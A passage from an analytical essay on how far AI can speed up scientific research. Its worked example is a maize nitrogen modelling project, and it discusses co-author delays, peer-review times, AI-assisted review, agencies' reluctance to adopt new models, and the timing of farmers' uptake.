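A more capable AI would still need somebody in the field, but that person could be less skilled. With good spoken instructions, a student might install a sampler that now takes an experienced technician, so the project would no longer stall when the technician is ill or leaves. An agent might also telephone farmers to ask about their manure. Reducing the need for people in the field any further would depend on robots and sensors that can withstand mud and cost less than employing a student.

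Whether AI can take responsibility for scientific work depends on what other people will accept. A fusion scientist told Hou et al. that colleagues are more comfortable trusting another person with important measurements. Better results from AI may change these attitudes over time, but a water authority's lawyers could still insist on a human signature long after AI becomes the better modeller.

Signing off on work can also take time if the signer has to understand it. Alpöge could publish a proof without fully understanding it because Lean had checked each step, but the maize modeller has no comparable tool. If AI calibrates the model in an afternoon but the modeller needs two weeks to understand it well enough to defend it at a public hearing, the calibration still takes about two weeks, a third of the 1.4 months allowed for all the technical work. Clear explanations from the AI could shorten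 this. The authority could also accept a fixed set of automatic checks in place of the modeller's understanding, but it would then have to answer to the farmers for that choice.

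## Review, publication and use of results

Once the maize team's modeller is ready to defend the analysis, the other authors have to approve the paper before the leader can submit it. AI can draft the text in an hour, but the leader then has to wait for the slowest co-author to reply. If each of five co-authors has an 80% chance of replying within two weeks, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or 33%. In the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, one biomedical researcher named "the response of the co-authors" as something that cannot change.

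### How long a paper waits for review

After submission, an editor decides whether the paper is worth reviewing, looks for two or three reviewers and waits for their reports. The authors then revise the paper, and the reviewers usually look at it again. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which review took 17 weeks and another that estimated a reviewer's work at about six hours per round.

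The 17-week figure comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), which analysed 3,500 review experiences that authors reported on a website between 2013 and 2016. Accepted papers spent an average of 17 weeks at the journal, over about two rounds of review, and authors took another 39 days to revise them. In the natural sciences, the averages were 14 weeks at the journal and 34 days for revision. Authors chose whether to report, so the sample may not be typical.

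The six hours per review is an assumption that Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) made in *A billion-dollar donation* to estimate the cost of reviewing. Surveys of reviewers had given 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. The paper also assumes that an accepted manuscript gets two reviews in the first round and one in the second, which makes 18 hours of work, less than 1% of the 14 weeks. A tool that doubled the reviewers' pace would save nine of those hours. For most of the 14 weeks, the manuscript is waiting for an editor to read it, for someone to agree to review it, or for that reviewer to find time.

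Hebenstreit and colleagues also write that preprints, papers posted online before review, take 199 days on average to reach publication, but 199 days is the median in their source, *The true latency of biomedical research papers* (Manganaro, 2024). Manganaro matched 129,769 biomedical preprints with their published versions, so the figure includes time lost when a first journal rejected the paper. The wait grew by four weeks between 2014 and 2019.

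Newer figures are mostly from the life sciences too. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) uses the submission and acceptance dates of 7.8 million articles. The Royal Society's *Publishing times* lists 2025 figures for six of the society's journals. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (2026) reports on a trial of a new review system, in which 14 of the 18 manuscripts had reached a journal by August 2026.

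| Source | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Huisman and Smits | Time at the journal, natural sciences, without revision | 98 days (average) |
| Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues | Submission to acceptance | 90 to 118 days (medians, depending on the authors' gender) |
| Royal Society | Submission to online publication | 140 to 258 days (medians, depending on the journal) |
| Manganaro | Preprint to publication | 199 days (median) |
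| *Discovery Stack Pilot* | Submission to publication | 13 months (average) |

The closest evidence for environmental modelling is older. In *How Long Is Too Long in Contemporary Peer Review?*, a 2015 survey, conservation biologists said that a first decision on a paper typically took 14.4 weeks and that about six would be best.

The waits for review and publication can be shortened. According to *The academic impact of Open Science*, biology preprints on COVID-19 treatments reached publication in a median of two months, compared with about five and a half for biology preprints in general. Huisman and Smits cite a journal that paid its reviewers and cut the median time to a first decision from 90 days to 70.

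Review and revision take 4.3 of the 8 months allowed for writing and review in the maize project, based on averages for the natural sciences. If the first journal rejected the paper after review, this would add about 16 weeks, more than a quarter of the 12.6 months that AI saves on the technical work.

### Why more papers can slow each paper

Papers, like grant applications, have become easier to write but not much easier to assess. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the 4.7 million articles published in 2020 required 21.8 million reviews, because rejected papers need reviewers too. That is 4.6 reviews, or about 28 hours of work, for every published article. A group that uses AI to publish one more paper a year therefore has to write four or five more reviews, or leave that work to others.

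Editors already struggle to find reviewers. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined about 550,000 people invited through ScholarOne, a system that thousands of journals use. Of these, 18% accepted, 45% declined and 37% never replied. At that rate, an editor who invites one person at a time and waits a week for each answer would need about five and a half weeks to find one reviewer, and almost seven if the acceptance rate fell to 15%. Inviting several people at once is faster, but it sends even more requests to the same busy people.

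Alvarez-Ponce and colleagues found no lasting rise in review times between 2003 and 2024, although the number of papers grew enormously. One explanation is that the number of researchers also grew, which added potential reviewers. Aczel and colleagues cite a study which found that individual researchers were not publishing more once it divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If AI raises the number of papers per researcher, it adds papers without adding reviewers, so past review times may be a poor guide to future ones.

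### More papers per researcher

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues measured such a rise in authors' output in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a program to recognise AI-style wording in abstracts and treated an author's first flagged preprint as the start of that author's AI use. Then they compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged preprints.

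Authors who started using AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The gains were larger, up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions than for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from AI making it easier to write in English.

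Comparing authors with their own past rules out lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not other changes that happen when they start using AI. For example, a modeller who finishes three projects in one spring may start using AI to write them up, but would have posted three papers anyway. The program can only flag people when they post something, so the recorded starting date always falls in a productive month. Kusumegi and colleagues say that they have not shown cause. Their data end before AI agents became common, so the effect may be larger now.

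*Nature* published the final version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* in 2026. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology and geology. "AI" here mostly means older machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not.

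Scientists who use AI may publish more papers than those who don't partly because of funding, since a well-funded laboratory may have both more AI and more papers. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes talent a less likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

They also found that AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its furthest point. The comparison does not show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. The most likely reason for the difference is that AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. In environmental science, that would favour research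 on rivers with long gauge records over research on nitrate below the roots.

Neither study measured how long a project took. Output can rise far more than speed, as in the earlier example of one modeller serving many maize projects. The *Nature* paper was accepted on 14 November 2025, 316 days after the journal received it on 2 January.

### AI-assisted review

AI can review a paper in minutes, so it could remove much of the wait. If AI reviews eliminated the 14 weeks at the journal, the maize project with tenfold faster technical work would take 32.2 months instead of 35.4. Its speed-up over the original 48 months would rise from 1.36× to 1.49×.

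A more cautious proposal keeps human reviewers. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) would have AI check each manuscript and return the weak ones to their authors before an editor looks for reviewers. The paper argues that finding reviewers is the slowest step. It does not promise a specific time saving, but notes that editors already reject unsuitable medical papers in about 11 days on average, while a first decision across all fields takes about 13 weeks. Good papers would benefit indirectly, because fewer papers would compete for the same reviewers.

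AI could also check some things more thoroughly than people do. A reviewer can rarely rerun a calibration in six hours. If a team shares its code and data, an agent can rerun the calibration overnight and recompute every claim in the paper, as the HydroMind team did with its agent's claims.

The main argument against AI review is that it could let flawed papers through faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which AI found some but not all of the mathematical and conceptual errors in papers. Those studies used older models, and current ones are much better. But an AI reviewer can have the same weaknesses as the AI that did the analysis. In the tests on climate-model output, different models made the same mistakes, and an AI reviewer prone to them would approve the results. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

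Good prose has also become a less reliable sign of good research. Among the preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, those with complex writing were more likely to be published if people had written the text, but less likely if AI had helped. An AI reviewer impressed by fluent writing would favour the wrong papers. Authors may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer.

Many reviewers already use AI without any formal system. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at recent AI conferences, and that most of this use was close to the deadline. Poor reviews can lengthen the process because authors have to answer them or submit elsewhere. Computing researchers interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) complained about this.

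Human review does not set a very high standard, though. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* reports that two committees at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, independently judged the same papers, and one would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted.

The harm from a missed error depends on how people use the paper. A mistake in a paper on calibration methods may delay other modellers by a few weeks, but a mistake in the maize team's nitrogen estimate could lead a water authority to impose the wrong limits on hundreds of farms. For a paper like that, it seems sensible to let AI rerun the model and check the numbers, and to ask a person whether it was right to leave ammonia out, though part of the wait for review would then remain.

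### Why agencies keep established models

An agency can take far longer to adopt a published model than reviewers took to assess it. All eight researchers in the biomedical survey rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and agencies have further reasons to be slow.

Agencies have a legal reason to use models that their own rules name. A farmer who appeals against a decision based on such a model can dispute the rainfall or soil type that staff entered, but has little chance of overturning the method. If the agency uses a model the rules don't name, it has to defend the method in every case.

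Another limit is comparability. Suppose an old model estimated a catchment's nitrogen loss at 40 kilograms per hectare in 2016 and 34 in 2026, a fall of 15%. A better model estimates the 2026 loss at 46. The agency can't tell whether losses fell until it reruns 2016 with the new model. AI agents can do hundreds of such reruns if somebody kept the old input files.

Staff also have to learn the new model well enough to explain its results to the people it affects. AI can answer their questions, but an agency with hundreds of local offices still has to train the staff in every office before it can treat farmers equally.

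US farm law shows how these reasons work together. The US Department of Agriculture published the Universal Soil Loss Equation, a simple formula for erosion by rain, in 1965 and revised it in 1978. In 1985 Congress decided that farmers who grew crops on highly erodible land without a conservation plan would lose federal farm payments. To decide which soils were at risk from water, the department used part of the equation:

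erodibility index = *R* × *K* × *LS* / *T*

A soil's erodibility index is *R* × *K* × *LS* / *T*, where *R* stands for rainfall, *K* for how easily the soil washes away, *LS* for the length and steepness of the slope, and *T* for the annual loss that the soil can tolerate. A soil with an index of 8 or more counts as highly erodible. With *R* = 170, *K* = 0.32, *LS* = 0.9 and *T* = 5, the index is 9.8. If a newer model put *LS* at 0.7, the index would be 7.6, and the farmer would no longer need a conservation plan even though the field had not changed.

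Also in 1985, the department began to develop WEPP, a process-based model meant to replace the equation, and it released the model in 1995. But the department's 1996 rules kept the old equation for classifying land, with the values its local offices had on file on 1 January 1990. The rules also introduced RUSLE, a revised version of the same equation, for judging conservation plans. When the local offices changed their software in the early 2000s, they moved to RUSLE2, a further revision that needed much the same information. If AI had finished WEPP in a month instead of ten years, the department would still have had to reclassify land, rewrite its rules and retrain its staff.

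Caution can also prevent harm. Overseer, a New Zealand model of how nutrients move through a farm, began as a tool for fertiliser advice. Regional councils later used its estimates to limit nitrogen losses from individual farms, for instance around Lake Taupō, where the rules took effect in 2011. In August 2021, when farmers there had been under the limits for ten years, a government-appointed scientific panel reported that it had no confidence that Overseer could show whether a change in farming raised or lowered the losses. Among other faults, the model used average weather, so it could not represent a single storm that washes nitrate out of the soil.

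### What farmers need

Farmers can try applying fertiliser later without a rule change, but they need a reason to think the result holds on their own land. In a 1990s project called FARMSCAPE, the Australian researchers behind APSIM measured the water and nitrogen in farmers' own fields, ran the model for those fields, and compared the simulated yields with what the farmers had harvested. Farmers who had been sceptical about models began to use the simulations to discuss their options.

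A result can also be right on average and wrong for a particular farm. Suppose applying fertiliser late saves 20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, worth $20. On heavy clay, a wet June keeps the tractor off the field one year in ten, and the unfertilised crop then yields 2 tonnes less, which costs the farmer $360. That averages $36 a year, more than the $20 saved, so waiting loses money. On sandy soil, which dries quickly, this might happen one year in forty, at an average cost of $9 a year, so waiting saves money. AI agents can run APSIM for thousands of individual fields, which makes such advice much cheaper. They need data on each farmer's soil and machinery, and many farmers will still want to try the practice on one strip of land for a season first.

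The season also determines when farmers can first use the result. The original maize project ends in September of its fourth year, so farmers can first use its result when they apply fertiliser late the following June, nine months after the paper comes out. The table compares this with faster versions of the project.

| Version of the project | Paper comes out | First June in which farmers can use it |
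|---|---|---|
| No AI | month 48, September | month 57 |
| Technical work 2× faster | month 41, February | month 45 |
| Technical work 10× faster | month 36, September | month 45 |
| Technical work 10× faster, no wait at the journal | month 33, early June | month 45 |
| The same, with 2 months less for writing and co-authors' comments | month 31, early April | month 33 |

Doubling the speed of the technical work brings the result to farmers a year sooner, but making that work ten times faster brings no further gain. Removing the wait at the journal does not help on its own, because the paper then comes out in early June, after farmers have planned their fertiliser in spring. Also saving two months on writing and co-authors' comments brings the paper out in April, so farmers can use it a year earlier.
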